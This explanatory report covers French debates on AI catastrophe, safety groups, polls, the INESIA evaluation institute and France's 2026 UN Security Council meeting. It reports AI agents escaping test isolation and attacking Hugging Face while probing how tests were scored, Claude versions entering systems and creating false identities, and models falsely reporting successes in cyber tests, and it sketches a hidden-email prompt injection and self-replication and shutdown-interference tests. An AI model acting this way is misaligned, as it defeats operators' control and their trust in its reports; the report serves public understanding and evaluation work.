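Yann LeCun, Arthur Mensch and Luc Julia are the best-known French sceptics about AI catastrophe. All three sat on the government's AI Commission, which asked in 2024 whether people should be afraid of AI and answered "No". The commission had no members from organisations devoted to catastrophic risk, and the French groups that now warn of catastrophe were only just starting then.

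### LeCun's two reasons for calm

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He led AI research at Meta for years and left at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company in Paris. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023). He was still dismissive in May 2026, when he described fears of extinction as "extremely destructive" and said they were making some teenagers depressed (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). That is a reason to speak carefully to teenagers, but it doesn't affect whether the fears are correct.

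LeCun's first reason for calm is that language models cannot plan. A person carrying a full cup knows that tilting it will spill the coffee. LeCun calls this kind of knowledge a world model, and he thinks a machine needs one to choose between actions. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he argued that developers will not build one by training on large amounts of text alone, and that machines must also learn from images, video and other noisy data. He regards large language models as essentially a dead end. He had made the same argument to the *New York Times* in January, according to NYU (2026).

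LeCun has also supported this view with a short calculation. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has about one chance in 22,000. On these assumptions, a model would almost never complete a long task correctly.

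LeCun's argument rests on the weak assumption that a model cannot recover from its mistakes. Programmers make mistakes all the time and still finish programs, because they run the code, see what breaks and fix it. Agents built on language models now do this too. The two OpenAI models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network in 2026 had to find a weakness, use it to get further in, and try something else when a step failed. LeCun could reply that software gives an agent quicker and more exact feedback than a kitchen does, and he may well be right that these models would make poor household robots. But hospitals, power grids and AI laboratories run on software, so an agent that can plan only on a computer can still do a lot of damage. His claim that language models lack the planning ability to be dangerous looks wrong after 2026, even if his wider theory of intelligence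 turns out to be right.

LeCun's second reason is that engineers can design safe systems. He proposes machines that search for a sequence of actions to reach a goal while obeying "guardrails" that users cannot override. A cooking robot, for example, would have a built-in rule against waving its arm while holding a knife near people. He adds that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and a machine would have it only if somebody built it in.

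Guardrails of this kind would be better than merely training a model to refuse bad requests, but they work only if the machine predicts the harm and the engineers have described it correctly. The point about domination is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need a desire to rule anyone to do so.

LeCun's two reasons for calm are in some tension. AMI Labs exists to build the world models that he says today's AI lacks. If it succeeds, machines will be able to plan in the way he describes, so his first reason will no longer hold and his case will depend entirely on the guardrails.

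### Mensch and Julia

Mensch's objection is more about responsibility. In October 2023, a month before France opposed binding duties for large models, he told a conference that Mistral's models were a tool, "almost as a programming language". Nobody blames a programming language for the malware people write in it. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported his conclusion that the companies building applications should make them safe. The following April, he called American technology bosses' fascination with artificial general intelligence "very religious" and said that, as an atheist, he did not believe in it (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*).

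He has also accused those bosses of changing the subject. In an interview reported in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, he called extreme risks "still science fiction". He said the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and that the companies with that influence were the ones talking about extinction. Mensch competes with these companies, so he has a commercial motive of his own. The danger he describes is serious, but it doesn't rule out the others. The campaigners for red lines list mass manipulation alongside weapons and loss of control.

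By 2026 Mensch was describing his own products differently. Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records his hearing on 12 May before an inquiry into France's digital dependence. He told the deputies that modern models could orchestrate cyberattacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. He wanted to persuade the army not to let Mythos, an Anthropic model, scan its code, because the army would become dependent on an American company, and he said that Mistral's models could find the same weaknesses. That is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a programming language, because a programming language does not search code for weaknesses.

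Stanciuc reported that Mistral signed the Paris Call in November 2026, and in doing so promised shutdown mechanisms. Mensch could agree to this without believing that AI might wipe out humanity, but it is still a change from his position in 2023, when he wanted the duties to fall on somebody else.

Luc Julia, an engineer who helped create the voice assistant Siri, rejects the word "intelligence" for AI. He published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist") in 2019, and that July the CESE, a consultative assembly of employers, unions and associations, questioned him for a planned study (CESE's *Questions à Luc JULIA* (2019)). In a December 2025 talk, he argued that the first AI was Pascal's adding machine of 1642 and that today's models are statistics drawn from data, and therefore a toolbox (notes in Franklin Paris' *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences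 Artificielles génératives* (2025)). He compared them to a hammer, which drives nails better than a hand does, but people decide where to hit.

Most of this argument is about what to call AI, but a statistical model can help someone make a nerve agent whatever people call it. Only the last step, that people decide what a tool does, matters for catastrophic risk. That is true of a hammer, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

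Julia's critics have mostly attacked his facts. In 2025 the philosopher Thibaut Giraud, who runs the YouTube channel Monsieur Phi, published a long video about errors in Julia's evidence to a Senate committee. In April 2026 the essayist Laurent Alexandre told a National Assembly mission that France should "stop the denial" about what AI can do, and called Julia too reassuring, according to Mind Map IA, an anonymous website.

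The clearest changes of mind about catastrophe happened outside France. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both began warning of catastrophe in 2023. Bengio, who was born in Paris but made his career in Canada, signed the open letter calling for a pause that March. Hinton left Google in May so he could speak freely. Organisers later paired him with Mensch for Ifri's public dialogue in France, *AI and Systemic Risks*.

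### The groups that warn

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) is the most visible of the French organisations. EffiSciences, an association with roots in the écoles normales supérieures, set it up in May 2024, according to its appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, its director and co-founder, lists a team of seven in his CV (Segerie (2026)). He also founded ML4Good, an AI safety training course that receives money from the European Commission and has run more than 20 times around the world. In its launch announcement, CeSIA said its courses at the École normale supérieure and on a leading master's programme were the first accredited AI safety courses in France.

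CeSIA wants governments to set binding limits on AI before a disaster. Its *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026) borrows an argument from finance, comparing AI to banking in the years before the crash. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers that new financial products had become too intricate for their own creators to understand. Risk had moved to institutions that supervisors were not watching, and bankers' pay rewarded short-term results. The comparison fits well for models that nobody fully understands, and for models that a company uses internally, where no supervisor may be looking. It is less useful for choosing a remedy, because governments could rescue the banks after the crash, and there may be no equivalent rescue from an AI that its operators cannot stop.

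SaferAI, which Siméon Campos founded in 2023, works on measuring the risk. It wants AI companies to manage risk as the nuclear and aviation industries do. A company would first decide how much risk it will tolerate, then turn that limit into pairs of measurements, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguards work. For example, if a model passed a certain score on a test of weapons knowledge, the company could release it only once its safeguards had blocked a set share of dangerous requests. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, no leading company scored above 35% for its risk management. The method depends on good tests, and a model that behaves better when it detects a test would make the measurement of what it can do unreliable.

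Pause IA, which dates from 2024, is the French branch of PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It asks for an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that they are safe. Like CeSIA and SaferAI, it is a non-profit that depends on outside money, but it relies far more on volunteers. PauseAI activists protested at the European Parliament in Brussels on 21 September 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *IA avancée*. The movement's Belgian coordinator cited an estimate there, which he attributed to Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction. This figure is a judgment that no single year's events can confirm or refute.

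Some French researchers had warned of the risks before any of these groups existed. In *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that making AI "robustly beneficial" was an urgent problem. Their main example was YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which already influenced billions of people while optimizing for a goal that none of them had chosen. Their position was unusual in France because it treated an everyday algorithm and a possible superintelligence as versions of the same problem.

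### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced a new appeal at the UN in New York, according to the launch press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). CeSIA ran the campaign with The Future Society, another non-profit, and Segerie and Niki Iliadis were the lead organisers. The organisers asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement.

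The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* give examples without endorsing any of them. Some concern how people use AI:

- letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons;
- letting a weapon kill without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring;
- passing off a machine as a person.

Other rules would limit what a system can do. Developers could not deploy a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. They also could not build one that can copy or greatly improve itself without permission, or one that its operators cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it. The shutdown rule would be the hardest to check. A tester can find out whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but proving that operators could always stop a system means ruling out situations nobody has tried.

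For enforcement, the organisers propose a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This resembles the World AI Organization that the French AI Commission suggested in 2024, but the organisers, unlike the Commission, think the gravest dangers are real enough to justify it.

*Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reported that more than 200 people had signed when the campaign began. The number later passed 300, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award. The signatories include Bengio, Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. French signatories include Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at the Sorbonne, the climate scientist Jean Jouzel, the former environment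 minister Brice Lalonde and Thibaut Bruttin, who heads Reporters Without Borders. Jouzel and Lalonde made their names in environmental politics, where acting before a disaster is proven is a much more familiar idea than in French AI policy.

The campaign does not commit itself to particular lines, so someone who cares only about surveillance and someone who fears extinction can both sign. But governments would have to settle the disagreements this leaves open.

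The organisers called red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", but by early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on a list of them. The Paris Call came closest among the French efforts, but only six countries signed it, and the United States and China were not among them. It set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA itself said it lacked teeth.

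Their warnings about the technology have proved more accurate. In 2025 the campaigners wrote that meaningful human control would become increasingly difficult in the coming years, and the attack on Hugging Face ten months later was an example. They also cited a forecast that AI could become able to copy itself and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027. The agents in July escaped an environment meant to isolate them, which is one of the skills an AI would need to spread this way. To survive on the internet, it would also have to steal a model's weights and find computers to run them on, so the forecast is still unresolved.

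### What does the French public think?

French people are more worried about catastrophe than the sceptics who advised their government. The most detailed evidence is a survey that Public First conducted for Politico in six Western countries. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reported its results in September 2026. CeSIA commissioned another survey from OpinionWay and published the results that spring in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*. Xinhua reported a third, by Elabe, in June. Cluster17's *Sondage Le Point IA* (2023) offers an earlier comparison.

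| Poll | People asked in France | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,094 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 62.3% at least moderate; 6.3% none |
| Public First, same survey | Same | Suspend the most advanced models, or continue for the benefits? | 48.3% suspend; 33.4% continue |
| Elabe, June 2026 | 1,503 adults in mainland France | Is AI mainly a threat or mainly an opportunity? | 54% threat; 45% opportunity |
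| OpinionWay for CeSIA, spring 2026 | Not published with the results | Do you fear a loss of control over some AI systems? | 75% yes |
| Cluster17, April 2023 | 2,242 people | Is AI progress for humanity? | 8% yes |

According to Levy, the 62.3% is made up of 26.6% of adults who chose a "moderate" risk, 23.5% who chose a significant one and 12.2% who chose a near-certain one. Without the "moderate" group, the share falls to 35.7%.

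Wording also complicates comparisons between countries. In the Public First survey, Germans and Spaniards were much less likely than the French to see at least a moderate risk. Americans seem to have been about as likely as the French to see one, since Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared the day after the fieldwork ended and so probably reports the same survey. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. People can be concerned about a risk they think is small, so the higher number doesn't mean that opinion had shifted.

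People can fear a future AI disaster without being hostile to AI today. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) analysed a survey of nine countries. In the survey, 35% of people in continental Europe said that AI already harms society, compared with 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons. In France and four other European countries, between 41% and 45% were neutral about AI's merits or did not know what to think of them.

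CeSIA campaigns for regulation, so its poll needs more caution than the others. When it asked whether AI should be "primarily oriented towards safety, rights and ethics" or towards "performance and innovation", 62% chose the first and 21% the second. Few people like to say they are against safety and ethics, so the question about speed is more informative. Only 8% wanted to accelerate AI in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it.

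Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that favours new technology, told reporters that the Public First results showed a classic technology panic that would fade as people gained experience. But only 4.8% of French people aged 18 to 24 never use AI, compared with 22% of all adults, and 55.3% of them want a pause, more than in any other age group. About a quarter of French respondents shared Mensch's suspicion of the companies' motives and thought that warnings from inside the laboratories were a marketing ploy, while about half thought they were sincere.

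Support for a pause crosses party lines, at 55.8% among voters for the left-wing New Popular Front, 50.6% among voters for Macron's coalition and 48.4% among National Rally voters. Support weakens when the question turns to competitiveness, with 42.6% willing to let France fall behind for the sake of safer AI and 40.2% unwilling, a difference that is not statistically significant in a sample of this size. In Britain and Canada, about 53% would accept falling behind. Half of French men would not accept it, compared with 31% of French women.

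## What does the French AI safety institute do?

INESIA, the French institution whose work most closely matches the public's fears about AI, tests whether advanced models threaten national security. The government launched it on 31 January 2025, and on 7 December 2026 it published what Boursorama described as its first work. It studies how people could misuse a dangerous model much more than whether operators could lose control of one.

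### Four bodies under one name

The government did not build a new agency. As Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* explained, INESIA's job was to bring together specialist bodies that already existed:

- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers get into networks.
- Inria, the research institute, studies how models work and how to test them.
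- The LNE, the national metrology laboratory, tests products of all kinds. By its own count in LNE (2025), it had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics.
- PEReN, a small team of data scientists, helps French regulators examine online platforms and algorithms.

The SGDSN and the DGE steer the institute together. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN and PEReN is attached to the DGE, so each steering body also oversees one of the institute's members.

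This arrangement gave INESIA experienced people from the first day, and its members already knew each other. A week after the launch, ANSSI presented an analysis of cyber risks to AI systems that the other three had co-signed, along with the CNIL, the defence AI agency and 19 international partners. But INESIA's researchers and engineers still work for their home institutions, which have other duties. If a cyberattack shut down several hospitals, for example, ANSSI would want its best people working on the response.

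It is also hard to say how much France spends on INESIA, because the money comes through its members and through state programmes with other names. Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI in September 2026, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That December, the state set aside almost ten times as much, €130 million, for using AI in cyber defence, as part of a €200 million plan, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l’IA défensive* (2026). The comparison suggests the government is more willing to fund defences that use AI than tests of AI, though neither sum is INESIA's budget.

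INESIA is not independent of the government. If it found that a Mistral model was dangerous, the DGE officials who help oversee its work would also have the job of helping Mistral succeed. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, published by the think tank Institut Montaigne in 2024, proposed a stronger body, a full AI authority, with an evaluation centre that year as the first step. It argued that France was already late, since Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced institutes in 2023. The government took roughly the first step, a year later than proposed, and then divided supervision of the EU AI Act among existing authorities.

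*Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a government text, called INESIA "une première en Europe" (a European first). That is true only of the EU, because the British institute had already been running for more than a year. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, said the institute would build trust and help people "use AI in confidence", according to Indiplomacy. That is an awkward aim for an evaluator, because its results may give people good reason to be less confident.

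### Which models can it test?

INESIA's members can pay to use any released model, like other customers, and can download open-weight models and examine them on their own computers. Testing a closed model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, is much harder because the developer has to cooperate.

The safeguards matter because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it. A tester who sees only the refusal learns how well the safeguards work, but not what would happen if someone got around them or stole the model. The British institute has tested OpenAI's models with the safeguards off, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

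European bodies have had trouble even with released models. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU agency that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, after late access and a technical incident.

INESIA could also examine closed models under the AI Act, because the EU's AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate the models it demands access to. ANSSI lists support for the Act among the purposes of INESIA's work, so French specialists could do this for the Commission even if France had no agreement with the developer.

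### The four areas of work

In cybersecurity, INESIA measures how much a model can contribute to an attack on an information system. ANSSI describes the second area, AI agents, in exactly the same words, which looks like a copying error. It adds that the results feed into security advice for organisations that deploy agents, which suggests that this work covers attacks where the model is the target as well as the attacker's tool. For example, if a company lets an agent read its email and pay its invoices, a criminal could send an email with a hidden instruction to pay a false invoice, and the agent might obey.

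The third area covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. In practice, INESIA measures the sensitive knowledge about biology and chemistry that models provide. This is a sensible place to start, because knowledge is a larger part of what someone needs to make a pathogen or a nerve agent than to make a nuclear bomb, where the main obstacle is getting the material.

A knowledge test is an imperfect measure of the danger a model poses. A model may answer an expert's questions correctly without being able to guide a beginner through laboratory work, where many attempts fail for reasons textbooks don't mention. It may also refuse a question but answer it when it is reworded, so a low score can understate the danger. The British institute has tried to measure the risk more directly by studying what novices can do in a laboratory with a model's help. These studies are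 slow and expensive, and require people and premises as well as computers.

The fourth area is information manipulation. INESIA measures how models respond to narratives in public debate. For example, a tester could ask several models about a false story from a foreign propaganda site and record whether each one repeats the story, disputes it or presents it as one opinion among others. The results help officials detect foreign campaigns. But somebody has to decide which narratives count as manipulation, which is delicate for an institute under the prime minister, especially a few months before a presidential election. Misjudging a domestic political argument would do more harm than misjudging a foreign hoax, because it would damage trust in the institute's other results.

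Several members also work together on personal data. On the day INESIA presented its results, ANSSI, Inria, PEReN and the CNIL released PANAME, a free tool that tests whether a model has retained personal data from its training, according to *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026). The CNIL had been asking developers to run such tests.

### The Linux kernel and the road tunnel

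The most substantial French results so far are in cybersecurity. On 7 December 2026, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report that starts from the observation that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematics and carry out complex technical tasks. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) reports that the tests involved a forged signature, a replica of a road tunnel, and flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

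In the tunnel test, models took control of the fans, which clear the smoke when a vehicle catches fire. In 1999, a fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel killed 39 people, most of them through smoke. A replica lets researchers study such an attack safely, but in a real tunnel, staff might notice that something was wrong and take over by hand.

According to Boero, the models stumbled as often as they impressed, and some reported successes that had not happened. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model's own account of what it did. These three tasks are well chosen because each has a result that someone can check independently. Evaluators can see whether the fans change speed and whether verification software accepts a forged digital signature, and other engineers can try to reproduce a flaw in the kernel.

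Imaginary successes waste defenders' time. Suppose a model reports 50 flaws in a program, only five of them are real, and an engineer needs four hours to check each report. Checking them all takes 200 hours, or 40 hours for each real flaw. If the team can check the reports automatically, by running the program and seeing whether it fails as the model predicted, the false ones take up very little of its time. Attackers can also check reports automatically, so a model's unreliability gives only limited protection against misuse.

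Although the French researchers were studying cyberattacks, their finding about false reports is also relevant to misalignment and loss of control. Operators who supervise an agent through its own reports will not know what it has done if those reports are false, whether the agent is confused or has learned that claiming success brings rewards.

### How does INESIA compare with the British institute?

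Six days earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had published results showing that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network. Euronews' *Deux modèles d'OpenAI réussissent en 5 h le test de piratage* (2026) reports that they needed five hours. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on the same network, and before April no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

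The two institutes' results are not directly comparable. The British network tests whether a model can complete a long attack from beginning to end, while the French tasks cover different skills, including one with physical consequences. The British institute has the advantage of having given the same task to one model after another, so it can tell a minister how fast the danger is growing, whereas INESIA has only begun to publish.

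| | INESIA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | November 2023 |
| Form | Grouping of four existing bodies | Part of the science and technology ministry |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers from the four members | Its own, including more than 100 technical staff |
| Money | Through the members and state programmes | About £66 million a year |
| Closed models before release | Needs the developer's agreement | Voluntary agreements with leading developers |
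| Loss of control | No separate area of work | Tests of self-replication, sabotage and evasion of oversight |

The British institute isn't independent of its government either, and its ministry also promotes the technology industry. Companies give it access voluntarily and could stop. But since 2023 it has had a budget and staff devoted to frontier models, which are probably the main reasons developers think it's worth giving it access.

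### Testing together

France helped launch the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, before it had an institute of its own. The network's ten founding members also included the European Commission, Britain and the United States. INESIA later became the French member.

The members have tested models together to see whether they would get the same results. In early 2025, specialists from several countries, including France, tested Mistral Large and a Google model in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy, and had both people and another model grade the answers. The safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. This finding was useful for France because a developer that tests its model only in English can miss failures that French users will find.

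A second exercise that summer tested agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in the methods than in the scores, since small choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets, can change the result. An agent that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9^10), so two institutes that allowed different numbers of attempts could both test it correctly and report very different levels of danger.

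In December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits INESIA's description of itself as an institute for evaluation. ANSSI says INESIA wants more technical cooperation with the other institutes in 2027, and the Paris Call also provides for shared evaluation.

### Does it test for loss of control?

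INESIA addresses loss of control only indirectly. Its mission includes studying the behaviour of advanced AI and limiting large-scale risks, which is broad enough to cover loss of control. But according to ANSSI, all the work in INESIA's four areas is meant to adapt the state's response to the risks AI poses to national security, and none of the areas is about systems that resist their operators.

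The cyber tests cover part of the problem. To escape, a model would have to break into computers, so a model that fails every cyber test is unlikely to succeed. Once models pass, evaluators also need a different kind of test, one that shows what the models will do when nobody has told them to attack. An evaluator might give an agent an ordinary task, tell it that the operators are about to shut it down, and watch whether it interferes. Or the evaluator might leave a monitoring program within the agent's reach and see whether the agent disables it.

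In April 2025, the British institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The best models could already rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but had difficulty passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. The institute also studies whether models sabotage work or hide their abilities from evaluators. These tests, too, are less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested.

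The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why skill and behaviour have to be studied together, because the agents used the hacking skills that OpenAI was measuring to attack a target outside the test. INESIA's members now also run hacking tests, so they need to contain the agents they test, whatever they think of the longer-term risk. In 2027, the institute plans to follow the diagnosis of incidents and develop French expertise in adversarial testing. Diagnosing an incident like the July attack would take INESIA beyond its current areas of work, because investigators would have to explain why the agents attacked as well as how they got in.

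## Why did France take AI accidents to the UN Security Council?

France called a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI for 23 September 2026, after a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. France held the Council's presidency that month, so it could choose the subject. The American government told the Council that it would not accept new global governance of AI. Seven weeks later, Macron obtained voluntary promises from companies and a small group of governments in the Paris Call.

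### What happened that summer

In October, Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot described the accidents in his article *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI models got around protections meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face, which Barrot called a Franco-American platform. In a second series of accidents, several versions of Anthropic's model Claude, which were also not supposed to have internet access, entered a company's systems without permission, created false identities and tried to send out malicious code.

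Barrot wrote that OpenAI's models were trying to steal the answers to the exercise they had to solve. METR, the evaluator that investigated the attack, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A developer can guard against theft by storing the answers more securely, but agents that try to learn what their graders reward may do so in any test, and perhaps in ordinary work that somebody will grade. METR's finding is therefore more worrying than Barrot's account, but it supports his main point that models can act outside the limits their designers intended.

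Barrot also thought it would be naive to assume that governments knew about every incident. On the day of the Council meeting, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public information, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The intrusion came before the attack on Hugging Face, but Albanese disclosed it about three months after it happened.

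None of these accidents came close to catastrophe, but they changed the French argument. A minister could now explain loss of control by naming the companies, the dates and a victim with French founders, instead of relying on forecasts or science fiction.

### Why the Security Council?

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and the president has a large say in the programme. France held the presidency in September, when heads of government and ministers gather in New York for the General Assembly, so Barrot could chair a meeting of ministers rather than ambassadors. France is far behind the United States and China in building AI, but it has one of the Council's five permanent seats and the same veto as they do, which probably made the Council an attractive place to raise the subject.

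The Council had discussed AI before the accidents, and French diplomats had already taken an interest. Britain chaired the first meeting in July 2023, at which China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse" (ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). In September 2025, speakers worried mainly about misuse and weapons, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. On 31 December 2025, France, Denmark and Greece supported a Slovenian statement on AI and international peace, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes as recognising both the technology's potential and the risks of irresponsible use. The 2026 meeting was the first to concentrate on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to *From the General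 Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI was one. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. A good precedent for this argument is the Council's 2004 requirement that every country keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent raises a similar problem.

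But this is an argument about misuse, and nobody had told the agents in July to attack Hugging Face. The case for bringing loss of control to the Council is less direct. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese military network. Chinese officers would see an intrusion from American computers and might not believe it was an accident. The Australian case was harmless by comparison, partly because Australia is an American ally, but it shows that an agent from one country can enter another government's systems without anyone intending it.

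### What did the experts and companies ask for?

Four people briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first. OpenAI's head Sam Altman, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue followed, in the order a French official had given The Brussels Times (*AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, had reported that two Chinese developers were also expected, but neither was among the four.

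Bengio told the Council that systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) that he wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI. Licensing would go further than anything France had proposed, because a developer without a licence would have to stop.

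Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and control them. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so by his own standard the company should have had better evidence before it ran them. He also asked for common ways to measure capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents.

Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said countries would also need ways to check what frontier models can do and whether others were keeping their promises. Finally, he proposed common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

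Delangue represented Hugging Face, the victim, but he was the least alarmed of the three executives. He said that the company had defended itself with AI, and that it had used a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. This complicates the case for strict safeguards, because a model that refuses to analyse an attack is less useful to defenders, though looser restrictions also help attackers. Delangue thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies or countries would have powerful AI. He proposed requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what their agents did, so that outsiders could learn from accidents.

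He also warned against science-fiction imagery. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, used such imagery when he compared AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also compared AI to the atom at the start of the nuclear age. "Just as with the atom back then", he said, the world had to regulate AI to benefit from it and "avoid the worst". Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported both comparisons in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

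In 2024, the government's AI Commission had compared AI to the railways, whose accidents people learned to manage. Comparing AI to nuclear technology suggests a much more serious danger. But AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can count and weigh, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in a few hours. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for explaining why countries should cooperate than how they would check one another.

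### How did the other powers reply?

Barrot wanted AI's capabilities to advance no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He asked governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism to govern AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected the last request. He told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. He also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).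 The American government was still open to some cooperation. That same week, it was working with China on a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and called for better supervision, emergency response and cooperation between countries. He also attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology, defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and encouraged open-source development, according to Xinhua. He invited other governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China had promoted. At another Council debate on 24 November, he warned against stretching the idea of national security too far (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). China agreed with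 France about the UN's role, but it used the subject to oppose technology restrictions, and its statements about testing models were much less specific than France's.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but he wanted each country to decide its own controls. He also wanted international dialogue to be between governments and by consensus, which would let any government block a common rule.

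British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband gave France the clearest support among the permanent members. The company heads were telling governments that companies could not prevent a disaster alone, and Miliband said "they are right". He wanted a single set of global standards, which Britain planned to pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027.

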